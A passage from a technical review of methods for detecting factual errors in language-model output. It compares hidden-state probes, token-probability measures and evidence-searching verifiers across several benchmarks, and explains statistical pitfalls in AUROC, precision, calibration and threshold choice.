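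The poor result for associated errors is harder to dismiss, because the probes had 1,000 examples of these errors to learn from. An AUROC of 0.69 could still reflect some signal beyond recall. Familiarity alone also doesn't explain an example from Azaria and Mitchell. SAPLMA gave "The Earth is flat" only a 3% chance of being true, even though the sentence had a higher probability than most of their other examples. However, that sentence was a well-known misconception given to the model, not an error the model generated.

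A detector with this weakness can still have a good overall score. Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors. If a detector had an AUROC of 0.69 on them and 0.93 on the rest, its overall AUROC would be 0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93, or 0.89. For the most popular subjects, associated errors made up about 29% of errors, and the same calculation gives 0.86. A single probe trained on both kinds of error would probably do worse, because this training lowered the AUROC for unassociated errors from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

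Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds separately. That requires access to the model's attention, but a tester without it can at least report results for popular and obscure subjects separately. The study covers only short completions by two fairly small models, so the proportions may differ for conversations or larger models.

### The dispute over long answers

Two 2025 papers seem to conflict on whether internal states can be used to detect errors in long answers, although both use LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts asking for detailed factual text. Qin, Zhou and colleagues conclude in *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* that internal states alone are no more reliable than guessing. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* reports AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for detectors that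 read hidden states.

Most of the disagreement comes from the term "internal states". Qin and colleagues use it for token probabilities and entropy, the signals of a gray-box detector. They also trained a probe on hidden-state vectors, following the design of MIND. The probe's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of true claims accepted and the share of false claims rejected) was 74.4% on LongFact and 77.0% on biographies, compared with 50% for guessing.

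The two papers' probe results are similar. If the scores of true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, a balanced accuracy of 74.4% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.82. The linear probe in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* scored 0.85 on a closely related model, Llama 3.1 8B.

The papers do disagree about token probabilities. On the same Llama 3.1 model, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.76 and entropy 0.74. Several differences between the tests could account for this:

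- Qin and colleagues had the model split its answer into separate claims, then scored the tokens of each claim. The other paper scored names, dates and similar details where they stood in the original text. Rewriting a claim may hide how uncertain the model was when it first wrote a name. Qin and colleagues did try using only the tokens that belonged to names and other entities, but this made little difference.
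- Qin and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter model under test to label its own claims, with the help of Google results. The other paper used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search. Random label errors pull AUROC towards 0.5, and the smaller model probably made more of them.
- Qin and colleagues rely mainly on charts in which the scores of true and false claims overlap. Scores with an AUROC of 0.76 would also overlap a good deal.

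Claude's labels were imperfect too. In the inserted-error test mentioned earlier, it missed 19% of the errors and marked 15.8% of the unchanged details as errors.

The most accurate detectors in both papers read the model's states and also alter the model using LoRA, a method that adds a small set of trainable weights. On LongFact, LoRA raised the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.85 to 0.89. Qin and colleagues got a balanced accuracy of 76.1% by training the model to judge claims, and 79.6% when they added explanations and practice questions. The added weights change the model's hidden states, so a tester can't run these detectors on saved states and has to run the finished answer through the altered model instead.

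The best detector in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* caught only 72% of the wrong details on LongFact when the threshold allowed false alarms on 10% of the correct ones. The researchers also used their detectors to stop a model mid-answer and make it abstain. Reducing errors substantially this way also removed about half of the correct answers.

### Moving a probe to new subjects and tasks

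SAPLMA was trained and tested on different topics, but most of the statements followed similar patterns. In *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) set a harder test with six datasets covering trivia, common sense, reading comprehension, conversation and mathematics. They trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the other five. They also tested training-free detectors on the same data. The table gives the range of average AUROCs across four models, two Llama and two Qwen.

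| Detector | Trained on labelled answers? | Average AUROC on the other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy probe | No, on semantic entropy | 0.52 to 0.53 |
| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.57 to 0.58 |
| Perplexity | No | 0.60 to 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.62 to 0.67 |
| EigenScore | No | 0.65 to 0.70 |
| ICR Probe, which tracks how states change between layers | Yes | 0.74 to 0.75 |
| SpikeScore | Yes | 0.75 to 0.79 |

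Both of the simpler probes did worse than perplexity, which takes almost no computation. Semantic entropy probes were barely better than guessing here, although the original paper's subtitle describes them as "robust and cheap".

SpikeScore, the method that Deng and colleagues propose, continues the conversation after the first answer. A program asks follow-up questions until there are 20 answers, and a SAPLMA probe scores each one. The method is based on the observation that a model that starts with a false answer is more likely to contradict itself later, which makes the probe's scores jump. SpikeScore measures the sharpest jump:

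SpikeScore = the largest value of |s₍ₖ₊₁₎ − 2s₍ₖ₎ + s₍ₖ₋₁₎|

where s₍ₖ₎ is the probe's score for answer k. If four scores in a row are 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3, the largest value is |0.3 − 1.8 + 0.3| = 1.2. If every score is 0.6, the result is 0. Adding the same amount to all the scores doesn't change it, which may be why the method copes better with new tasks. A probe that rates everything in a new dataset as suspicious can still produce a useful SpikeScore.

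Deng and colleagues also derive a lower limit of 0.775 for SpikeScore's AUROC. They base it on their observations that the average score for wrong answers was at least twice that for correct ones, and that neither group's scores varied too widely. They checked these conditions on Llama 3.1 8B, but that model's measured AUROC was clearly below the limit with two of the six training datasets, and was as low as 0.745. The conditions were checked on a mixture of the test datasets, while the AUROCs are averages over separate datasets, so the limit doesn't seem to apply to those averages.

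SpikeScore's lead over ICR Probe was about 0.04 on two of the models but 0.01 or less on the other two. SpikeScore also needs 19 more answers for each one it checks, which removes the main advantage of a probe.

Training on more varied text may be a simpler solution. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* trained its detectors on about 25,000 answers covering many subjects. The linear probe for Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.86 on medical questions that weren't in the training data, about the same as on LongFact. It scored 0.85 on mathematics problems, although its training labels marked only invented details such as names and dates. Semantic entropy did equally well on these problems.

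The length of the training answers also matters. Probes trained only on long answers scored within 0.05 of those trained on short answers when both were tested on short answers. When both were tested on long answers, the probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower. Short answers are easier to label, but they are a poor substitute for long ones if the detector will be used on long text.

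### Changes in wording

Small changes in wording can also affect a probe's performance. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typing mistakes to true and false statements, negated them, changed their word order and translated them into French and Spanish. Probes for Llama 3.1 8B had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on the original SAPLMA statements, but the scores fell as the statements became less like ordinary text, measured by perplexity.

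Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered statements, so the decline means that true and false statements had become harder to tell apart in the hidden states, not just that old probes had failed to adapt. The same happened with exam questions that the model had answered correctly. Retraining alone may not restore a probe's accuracy, so a tester whose users make many spelling mistakes or write in several languages should include questions like theirs in the test.

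### Moving to another model

Switching to another model requires recording its internal states and training a new probe. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tests probes on the states of an inspector model, which the paper calls an observer. Recording these states took less than an hour per model on one A100 graphics processor. Each probe in the paper works with only one layer and one numerical precision.

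An easier approach is to keep the probe with its model and run both on another model's text. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* tested this with five models from four families. AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on text from the probe's own model. Detectors based on larger models did better, and all detectors found errors more easily in text from smaller models. This fits the earlier point that a probe on a second model's states relies on what that second model has learned.

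Labelled text from one model can also help train a detector for another. In the same study, a detector for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model performed about equally well whether it was trained on Llama 3.1 8B's answers or Mistral's own, with a difference of at most 0.02. MIND lost much more accuracy when Su, Wang and colleagues trained it on other models' text. One explanation suggested earlier was that the model reads text during training but writes it during testing. That can't fully explain the loss, because the Mistral detector went through the same change. MIND's cruder labels may have contributed, and so may its small classifier, which can't adapt the model's states as LoRA does.

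It remains unclear how much accuracy a tester loses by using an observer model instead of the model that wrote the text. *Grounding Probes* doesn't test a probe on the writing model's own states for comparison, partly because two of the models that wrote the RAGTruth answers are closed.

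## Scoring detectors and telling real differences from noise

AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a user applies only one, and two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the chosen threshold. Suppose detector A scores half of the wrong answers above every correct answer, but can't tell the other half from correct answers. Detector B scores half of the correct answers below every wrong answer, but can't tell the other half from wrong answers. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. Detector A can flag half of the errors without a false alarm. Detector B can't, but it can clear half of the correct answers without missing an error.

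### Rare errors and false alarms

AUROC also takes no account of how common errors are. Suppose a detector catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of correct answers. If the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.88 however often the model errs. The share of its flags that are right, called precision, depends heavily on the error rate:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

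Here π is the share of answers that are wrong, r is the share of errors caught (recall) and f is the share of correct answers flagged. For 1,000 answers:

| Wrong answers | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 200 (20%) | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 40 (4%) | 32 | 192 | 14% |
| 10 (1%) | 8 | 198 | 4% |

An error rate of 4% is close to GPT-4's in the question-answering part of RAGTruth. To reach 80% precision at that rate while still catching 80% of errors, the detector could flag only eight of the 960 correct answers, so its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to 0.8%. A detector therefore has to improve as models improve to keep the same precision. Precision on a benchmark in which half the answers are wrong is a poor guide to precision with a strong model. It is better to report recall and the false-alarm rate, then calculate precision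 for the error rate users will meet.

### Measures for particular uses

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. It is more informative than AUROC when errors are rare, because it shows how many false alarms come with each level of recall. But guessing gives an area under the curve equal to the error rate, so areas from datasets with different error rates aren't directly comparable. In *The Illusion of Progress*, when the prompt contained no examples, perplexity had an area of 0.82 on Llama's SQuAD answers and 0.51 on its TriviaQA answers. Its AUROC was lower on SQuAD (0.69) than on TriviaQA (0.79). The judge had marked 75% of the SQuAD answers wrong but only 29% of the TriviaQA ones, so perplexity was only slightly better than guessing on SQuAD and much better on TriviaQA.

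Precision and recall at one threshold suit a system that sends flagged answers to a person. If the system withholds doubtful answers, the natural measure is the accuracy of the remaining answers after it rejects a fixed share. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the system rejects the 100 with the highest error scores. If 60 of those are wrong, accuracy among the remaining 900 rises from 80% to 84%. A perfect detector would raise it to 89%, and random rejection would leave it at 80%.

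Calibration matters if users will read the score as a probability. A detector is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers that it scores near 0.7 are wrong. Expected calibration error sorts the scores into bins and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average score in bin b − share wrong in bin b|

where n_b is the number of answers in the bin and N is the total. Suppose 100 answers score 0.9 and 60 of them are wrong, while another 100 score 0.2 and 10 are wrong. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.1, and the ECE is 0.2.

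A well-calibrated detector can still fail to separate correct answers from wrong ones. If 20% of answers are wrong, a detector that scores every answer 0.2 has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. In HalluScan, Cherif found that semantic entropy had the lowest ECE (0.083) but an AUROC of only 0.53. The detector with the highest AUROC, 0.69, asked the model to evaluate itself and had an ECE of 0.39.

Calibration also depends on the error rate. If a detector is calibrated on data in which half the answers are wrong, a score of 0.8 means the odds are 4 to 1 that an answer is wrong. For a model that errs 4% of the time, the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 24, or a probability of about 0.14.

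### How much a score can vary by chance

A different set of questions would give a slightly different AUROC. The 1982 publication by Hanley and McNeil includes a widely used approximation for its standard error (SE):

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

where A is the AUROC, n₁ is the number of wrong answers and n₀ the number of correct ones. Q₁ = A / (2 − A) estimates the chance that two random wrong answers both outscore the same correct one. Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A) estimates the chance that one wrong answer outscores two correct ones.

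With an AUROC of 0.75, Q₁ is 0.600 and Q₂ is 0.643. For 250 wrong and 250 correct answers, the standard error is about 0.022, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.71 to 0.79. If only 20 of the 500 answers are wrong, the standard error rises to 0.064 and the interval extends about 0.13 either way. At that error rate, a tester would need about 4,300 questions to match the precision of the evenly split set.

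Li and colleagues published 95% intervals for some of the OpenHalDet results. On 1,964 TriviaQA answers, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.83, with an interval from 0.81 to 0.85. On 33 answers to HumanEval programming tasks, its AUROC was 0.53, with an interval from 0.30 to 0.77. The second interval is so wide that perplexity could be fairly good at detecting errors on these tasks, no better than chance, or worse than chance.

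An interval can also be too narrow when the test set contains very few errors. In HalluScan, a detector that compares repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.93 on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, with a published interval from 0.88 to 0.98. Only five of the 200 answers were wrong. HalluScan calculated the interval by resampling the answers, so every resample could only reuse those five errors. The formula above gives a standard error of about 0.08, more than three times what the published interval implies.

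Another weakness of the 0.93 is that it pools answers from four models, although all five errors came from one of them, SmolLM2. On SmolLM2's answers alone, the detector's AUROC was 0.78. As with RAGTruth, part of the pooled score probably came from differences between the models.

### Comparing two detectors on the same answers

Some answers are easy for most detectors and others are hard. If a test happens to include many easy ones, all the AUROCs will tend to rise together. The difference between two detectors therefore varies less than their separate intervals suggest, and a paired test takes this into account:

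SE(difference)² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ × SE₁ × SE₂

where ρ is the correlation between the two AUROC estimates. Suppose each has a standard error of 0.022 and the gap is 0.05. If the detectors had run on separate sets of answers, ρ would be 0 and the 95% interval for the gap would run from −0.01 to 0.11. With a ρ of 0.6, it runs from 0.01 to 0.09, which excludes zero.

The paired bootstrap is one of two common ways to test whether two detectors' AUROCs really differ. It draws answers at random with replacement until it has a new test set of the same size, then calculates both AUROCs on that set and records the difference. The R package described in *pROC* repeats this 2,000 times by default and uses the standard deviation of the differences as the standard error. It keeps the numbers of wrong and correct answers the same in every new set. If a test includes several answers to one question, or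 several claims from one answer, the program should resample whole questions, because related items tend to be right or wrong together.

DeLong's test needs no resampling. For each wrong answer, it finds the share of correct answers that score lower, and for each correct answer, the share of wrong answers that score higher. It estimates the variances and covariance of the two AUROCs from these shares. It then divides the difference in AUROC by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution, as *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* explains.

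*On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* points out that DeLong's test assumes trained, fixed models and an independent test sample. A probe trained on some of the test answers would break the independence assumption. Neither method accounts for the variation from retraining a probe, drawing new repeated answers or relabelling, unless the tester also repeats those steps.

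Picking the best of many detectors on each dataset is also a problem, because the winner is determined partly by luck. UniFact compares the best of 13 hallucination detectors with the best of four verifiers, using 500 questions per dataset and no confidence intervals. On Natural Questions with Llama, Su and colleagues report 0.763 for the best hallucination detector and 0.754 for the best verifier.

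Suppose all 17 detectors were equally good, and their scores had independent chance errors with a standard error of 0.022. The best detector in the group of 13 would on average score 0.036 above its true value, and the best in the group of four 0.022 above. The larger group would therefore appear to win by 0.014, more than the observed gap of 0.009. Chance errors are correlated when detectors are scored on the same answers, but even at a correlation of 0.5 the larger group's expected advantage is 0.010. A tester can avoid this bias by choosing one detector from each group on half of the questions and comparing the two on the other half.

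### Setting thresholds

If a tester tries every threshold on the test answers and reports the best F1, that score will overstate how well the detector does on new answers, because the best threshold is partly due to luck. The tester should choose the threshold on a separate validation set. OpenHalDet, for example, uses 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

The validation set also has to be large enough. If a threshold flags five of 100 correct validation answers, its true false-alarm rate on new answers could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 10%.

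A threshold chosen on one dataset can also fail on another with a different error rate. Cherif's three datasets had error rates of 2.5% (ARC-Challenge), 74% (Natural Questions) and 93% (TruthfulQA), although some of this spread may come from labelling answers by matching them to the reference. Thresholds chosen for the best F1 on TruthfulQA gave an average F1 of 0.06 on ARC-Challenge and 0.82 on Natural Questions, where flagging every answer would have scored 0.85. Maximising F1 where most answers are wrong favours a threshold that flags nearly everything, and where errors are rare, most of those flags are false alarms.

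### When a detector ranks answers backwards

In UniFact, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.288 with Llama on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects. With 500 questions, that is too far below 0.5 to be due to chance.

The first thing to check is the code, since it may treat a confidence score as an error score or swap the labels. If the code is correct, the model may be the cause. Cherif suggests that small models often repeat the same common misconceptions but phrase correct answers in many ways, which would make semantic entropy higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

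Reversing the scores would turn 0.288 into 0.712, but a user couldn't have known to do this without labelled answers. Cherif reversed the scores of three of HalluScan's six detectors after seeing the results. This raised the score of one, a verifier that retrieved evidence, from 0.38 to 0.62 on TruthfulQA. On all the answers together, it scored 0.454 after the reversal, so it had scored 0.546 before. A direction that suits one dataset may be wrong for another, so testers should choose it on validation data and keep it fixed.

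None of the AUROCs in OpenHalDet's main results is below 0.5, even though several detectors performed at about chance level. Li and colleagues mention a common rule for setting the direction of scores, and say they fixed the direction on the full test set when calculating confidence intervals. If the rule reverses the scores whenever the AUROC is below 0.5, so that 0.4 becomes 0.6, weak detectors will look better than they are. The published HumanEval results for the smaller Llama model are consistent with a test set of 10 answers in one class and 23 in the other. On a set that small, random scores would have an average AUROC of about 0.59 under such a rule.

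### Answer length and other simple baselines

*The Illusion of Progress* compared established detectors with three measures of length: the length of the main answer, and the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of ten sampled answers. The table shows AUROC against the judge's labels, averaged over three datasets, for prompts that included examples.

| Score | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
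| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of the main answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Average length beat perplexity and EigenScore on Mistral, and variation in length narrowly beat EigenScore on Llama. The paper's claim that length rivals or exceeds semantic entropy is less convincing, because average length beat semantic entropy in only one of the six combinations of model and dataset, by 0.007, and tied in another. Without examples in the prompt, average length had a mean score of 0.68 on Llama and 0.65 on Mistral, compared with 0.76 and 0.71 for semantic entropy.

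The paper suggests that models add detail to keep a false answer coherent, and that one error leads to more. Refusals may also contribute, because the labels count them as hallucinations and they are usually full sentences, while the examples in the prompt encourage answers of one or two words. Some of what a length score detects could therefore be refusals rather than factual errors.

Some complex detectors may be measuring length indirectly. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral. Perplexity's was 0.84 on Llama but −0.42 on Mistral, so the relationship can differ between models.

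The repetition experiment described earlier also raised AUROC on SQuAD and TriviaQA, but it used ROUGE labels, so it mainly shows a flaw in the labels. To find out whether a detector provides information about errors beyond what answer length provides, a tester can group answers of similar length and calculate AUROC within each group.

Every study should report a few simple baselines on the same answers:

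- Random scores and flagging everything, because F1 and the area under a precision-recall curve can be high without any skill.
- The length of the answer, plus the average and variation in length if the study draws repeated answers.
- Perplexity, if token probabilities are available.
- A score that ignores the answer, such as the popularity of the subject. For pooled data, another option is the error rate of the model that wrote each answer.
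- For a verifier, the same checker without evidence.

### Metrics that disagree with people and with each other

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested several automatic hallucination metrics against existing labels. Three of the five test sets came from Begin, a benchmark with human labels, and two came from HaluEval. Most of the data came from conversations in which a model had to rely on a supplied text, so the labels mainly show whether a response was unfaithful to that text.

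Results varied widely between datasets. Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue, had a weighted F1 of 0.83 on one Begin set but 0.49 on HaluEval's dialogues, slightly worse than guessing. Weighted F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and faithful answers, weighted by how common each type of answer is. The best average was 0.74, from a judge using GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model than the GPT-4 the paper names. Correlations between the metrics were mostly weak, and one was moderately negative.

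The other two Begin sets show why a study should include the flag-everything baseline. About 82% of their answers were hallucinated. UniEval's consistency score labelled all but one answer in each set as hallucinated, yet its weighted F1 scores were 0.75 and 0.74. The judge scored 0.84 and 0.71, so it did worse than UniEval on the second set. Kulkarni and colleagues had chosen the threshold for each continuous score to maximise weighted F1, which probably encouraged such over-flagging. They call the resulting agreement with better metrics a "mirage".

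Some of the disagreement came from abstentions. Gemma models often declined to answer, which lowered their scores on a metric that compares an answer's meaning with the source text. The judge and Critic gave these models better scores.

### Cost per hundred answers

Two detectors with similar AUROCs can differ a hundredfold in running time. Li and colleagues measured how long OpenHalDet's detectors took to process up to 100 examples with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on one H800 graphics processor. The times include gathering signals, training and scoring, and are averaged over four datasets.

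| Detector | Seconds per 100 examples | Extra replies per example |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4.5 | 0 |
| SAPLMA | 4.6 | 0 |
| Stated confidence | 10.9 | 1 |
| MIND | 84.3 | 0 |
| Self-evaluation | 173.9 | 1 |
| EigenScore | 433.7 | 5 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment classifier | 441.1 | 5 |
| Semantic entropy | 443.8 | 5 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 452.9 | 5 |

Generating the extra answers takes nearly all of the time in the slowest group. Comparing the answers by their wording takes 435.3 seconds in total, including generation, and using an entailment classifier instead adds only about six seconds.

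SAR, a detector that weights uncertainty by how similar the sampled answers are, has a listed time of only 5.1 seconds even though it needs five extra answers, so that time seems to exclude generating them. The semantic entropy probe has the longest listed time only because it includes generating the repeated answers used in training. Once trained, the probe scores an answer in less than a millisecond.

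The AUROCs printed beside these times are a poor guide to accuracy because they come from the same small samples. SAR has an AUROC of 0.85 on the samples but averages 0.70 on the full versions of the same four datasets. SAPLMA has 0.58 on the samples and averages 0.72 on the full versions.

OpenHalDet doesn't include verifiers, whose cost depends on searches and calls to the checker. A tester can time them the same way and list any paid searches or model calls separately.

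The time people spend checking flags can matter more than computing time. With a 4% error rate, the detector in the earlier example flags about 22 of 100 answers, 19 of them wrongly. At two minutes per flag, checking them all takes about 45 minutes, compared with seven minutes of computing for semantic entropy. Halving the false-alarm rate would save about 19 minutes, more than switching to a detector that needed no computing time.

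## Comparing both kinds of detector on the same answers

UniFact, which Su and colleagues released in December 2025, is a direct attempt to score hallucination detectors and verifiers on the same answers. It handles each question in three steps:

1. The target model writes an answer, and the program saves its token probabilities and internal states, along with five more answers.
2. A judge model compares the main answer with the reference answer and the dataset's evidence, and labels it correct or wrong.
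3. Every detector scores the main answer. Hallucination detectors use the saved signals. Verifiers use the question, the answer and whatever they find in a copy of Wikipedia, without access to the evidence behind the label.

The six question sets contain 500 questions each. Those from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA mostly ask for a single fact. Two sets of comparison questions, one from HotpotQA and one from 2WikiMultihopQA, ask about two named things, such as which of two bands formed first. The sixth set, also from 2WikiMultihopQA, contains "bridge" questions, which require an intermediate step, such as identifying a film's director to say where that person was born.

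Su and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B each answer all 3,000 questions, then ran 13 hallucination detectors and four verifiers on the answers. Two verifiers prompt a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, for a score between 0 and 1. The other two use BERT, a much smaller language model, which the researchers trained as a classifier. In each pair, one verifier searches with the question alone and the other with both the question and the answer. All four read the three best-matching passages from a collection of 21 million, each about 100 words long.

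### Results of the head-to-head test

The table shows the highest AUROC that each kind of detector reached.

| Model and questions | Best hallucination detector | Best verifier | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.767 (SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore version) | 0.736 (BERT) | Hallucination detector, by 0.031 |
| Llama, NQ-Open | 0.763 (SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore version) | 0.754 (prompted model) | Hallucination detector, by 0.009 |
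| Llama, PopQA | 0.804 (MIND) | 0.826 (BERT) | Verifier, by 0.021 |
| Llama, HotpotQA comparison | 0.754 (length-normalised entropy) | 0.741 (BERT) | Hallucination detector, by 0.013 |
| Llama, 2Wiki comparison | 0.765 (length-normalised entropy) | 0.781 (BERT) | Verifier, by 0.017 |
| Llama, 2Wiki bridge | 0.699 (length-normalised entropy) | 0.649 (BERT) | Hallucination detector, by 0.051 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.745 (distance between answers' meanings) | 0.812 (prompted model) | Verifier, by 0.067 |
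| Qwen, NQ-Open | 0.705 (P(True)) | 0.747 (prompted model) | Verifier, by 0.043 |
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.813 (token uncertainty weighted by attention) | 0.762 (BERT) | Hallucination detector, by 0.051 |
| Qwen, HotpotQA comparison | 0.728 (distance between answers' meanings) | 0.769 (prompted model) | Verifier, by 0.041 |
| Qwen, 2Wiki comparison | 0.745 (P(True)) | 0.640 (BERT) | Hallucination detector, by 0.105 |
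| Qwen, 2Wiki bridge | 0.721 (MIND) | 0.590 (prompted model) | Hallucination detector, by 0.131 |

Hallucination detectors lead on four of the six sets with Llama and three of the six with Qwen. Su and colleagues conclude that neither kind is better overall. That seems right, but the individual wins are weak evidence. Five of the six margins for Llama are 0.031 or less, too small to distinguish from chance with 500 questions. The best of 13 detectors is also more likely than the best of four to score well by chance, as explained in the previous section.

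The scores in the second column come from six different detectors, so no single detector achieved all of them. Hallucination detectors beat verifiers by the most on Qwen's bridge questions, but only because of MIND. The next-best hallucination detector scored 0.570 there, less than the best verifier.

Comparing the same two detectors throughout, one of each kind, is more informative. Over all 12 combinations of model and question set, the best verifier is BERT searching with the question and answer, which averages 0.690, and the best hallucination detector is length-normalised entropy, which averages 0.688. Entropy scores higher in seven of the 12 combinations, but BERT has the slightly higher average because of PopQA, where it leads by 0.23 with Llama and 0.13 with Qwen. Without PopQA, entropy averages 0.705 and BERT averages 0.672.

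Su and colleagues also conclude that verifiers are more stable than hallucination detectors when the target model changes, but their results give this little support. Between Llama and Qwen, AUROC on the same question set changed by an average of 0.076 for verifiers and 0.082 for hallucination detectors. Without P(True) and MIND, the average change for the other 11 hallucination detectors was 0.064, smaller than for the verifiers.

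### How the design affects these results

BERT's high scores on PopQA may depend little on the evidence. On Llama's answers, it scored 0.83 when the search query was the question and 0.81 when the query also included the answer. Given the same passages, the prompted model scored 0.51 and 0.49, which is no better than guessing.

One possible reason is that Su and colleagues trained BERT on answers to other questions, using labels from UniFact's own judge. PopQA's questions follow fixed templates, so BERT could have learned which types of question the target models usually get wrong. That would raise its AUROC even if it didn't use the passages. Running BERT without passages would show how much it relied on them, but Su and colleagues don't report this test.

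The prompted verifier's instructions may also have lowered its accuracy on PopQA. Under these instructions, information that is missing from the passages counts as a hallucination, so the verifier can mark a correct answer wrong when the search fails to find information about an obscure person.

Among the hallucination detectors, only SAPLMA and MIND need training. Su and colleagues say that all the hallucination detectors used their original settings, but don't say which data they trained these two on. If SAPLMA was trained on its original true and false statements, it was tested on a different kind of text, while BERT was tested on the kind of answers it was trained on. SAPLMA averaged only 0.56 in UniFact, which is hard to interpret without knowing how it was trained.

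The labels may favour the prompted verifiers, because Qwen2.5-32B is both the judge and the verifier. The two tasks differ in that only the judge has the reference answer. But both sets of instructions treat unsupported information as an error, and the model may misread the same answers in both roles.

The questions suit verifiers too, since Wikipedia can answer most of them. But the search method suits them poorly, because it matches words and returns three short passages, which may not cover both steps of a bridge question. On Qwen's bridge questions, three of the four verifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.51. A better search might help the verifiers there, while questions about recent news or a company's internal documents might hurt them.

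Both target models date from 2024 and were fairly small even then. In the sample that people checked, the judge labelled 56% of the answers as incorrect. Stronger models make fewer mistakes on such questions, and their mistakes may be of a different kind, so the detectors may rank differently on their answers.

It is also unclear how the answers were produced. The paper's main text describes greedy decoding, but the appendix lists random sampling at a temperature of 0.8, with a limit of 30 tokens per answer. If the appendix is correct, the main answer is a random draw, and the limit would cut some answers off mid-sentence.

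Some hallucination detectors scored well below 0.5. Of their 156 AUROCs, 18 are below 0.45, compared with none of the verifiers' 48. Reversing these scores wouldn't change which kind of detector did better on any question set. But the low scores, along with other studies of the same detectors, give reason to ask whether each method worked as its inventors intended.

### OpenHalDet's wider test of hallucination detectors

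Li and colleagues published OpenHalDet in June 2026. It covers 16 hallucination detectors, 17 datasets and four main target models, with some tests on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It includes no verifier that searches for evidence, so it can't show which kind of detector is better, but it provides a second set of results for several detectors that UniFact also tested.

The table gives the average AUROC over all 17 datasets for nine of the detectors.

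| Detector | Access | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | White-box | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| MIND | White-box | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| PRISM (a probe that adds a prompt about truthfulness) | White-box | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| ICR Probe | White-box | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| CCS (a probe trained on contrasting versions of an answer) | White-box | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
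| Self-evaluation | Gray-box | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity | Gray-box | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | Gray-box | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment classifier | Black-box | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

SAPLMA has the highest average on two models and MIND has the highest on the other two. Both use the model's internal states, but so do CCS and ICR Probe, which do worse than perplexity, so access to internal states doesn't guarantee a good detector. White-box detectors as a group have the highest average on three of the four models, but their lead over the gray-box group is at most 0.013. On the smallest Llama, the gray-box average is slightly higher.

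The best detector also depends on the task. On multilingual questions with the smallest Llama, SAR, which needs only sampled answers and their probabilities, scored 0.80 and MIND scored 0.75. On mathematics with Qwen3 14B, length-normalised entropy scored highest, at 0.83. The mathematics result is uncertain because the model seems to make very few errors on one of the two datasets. The published scores for that dataset are consistent with a test set of five answers in one class and 135 in the other.

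SAPLMA and MIND had a large advantage in this test because Li and colleagues trained them on 60% of each dataset, using the same kind of labels as in the test. MIND's inventors meant it to learn from Wikipedia continuations without any correctness labels, but Li and colleagues considered that method too closely tied to its original setting. Their results therefore show how well MIND's choice of hidden states works with labelled answers, but not how well its automatic labelling works.

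When Deng and colleagues tested probes on datasets the probes hadn't been trained on, the ranking was almost the opposite of OpenHalDet's, with ICR Probe far ahead of SAPLMA. Someone who has labelled answers from the exact task might choose SAPLMA based on OpenHalDet, while someone who expects new tasks might choose ICR Probe based on Deng and colleagues' results. The rankings could also differ because the two teams programmed ICR Probe differently.

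### Different scores for the same detector

All three studies below tested detectors on TriviaQA answers from Llama 3.1 8B. The figures from *The Illusion of Progress* are for prompts without examples and use the labels from that paper's judge.

| Detector | UniFact | OpenHalDet | *The Illusion of Progress* |
|---|---|---|---|
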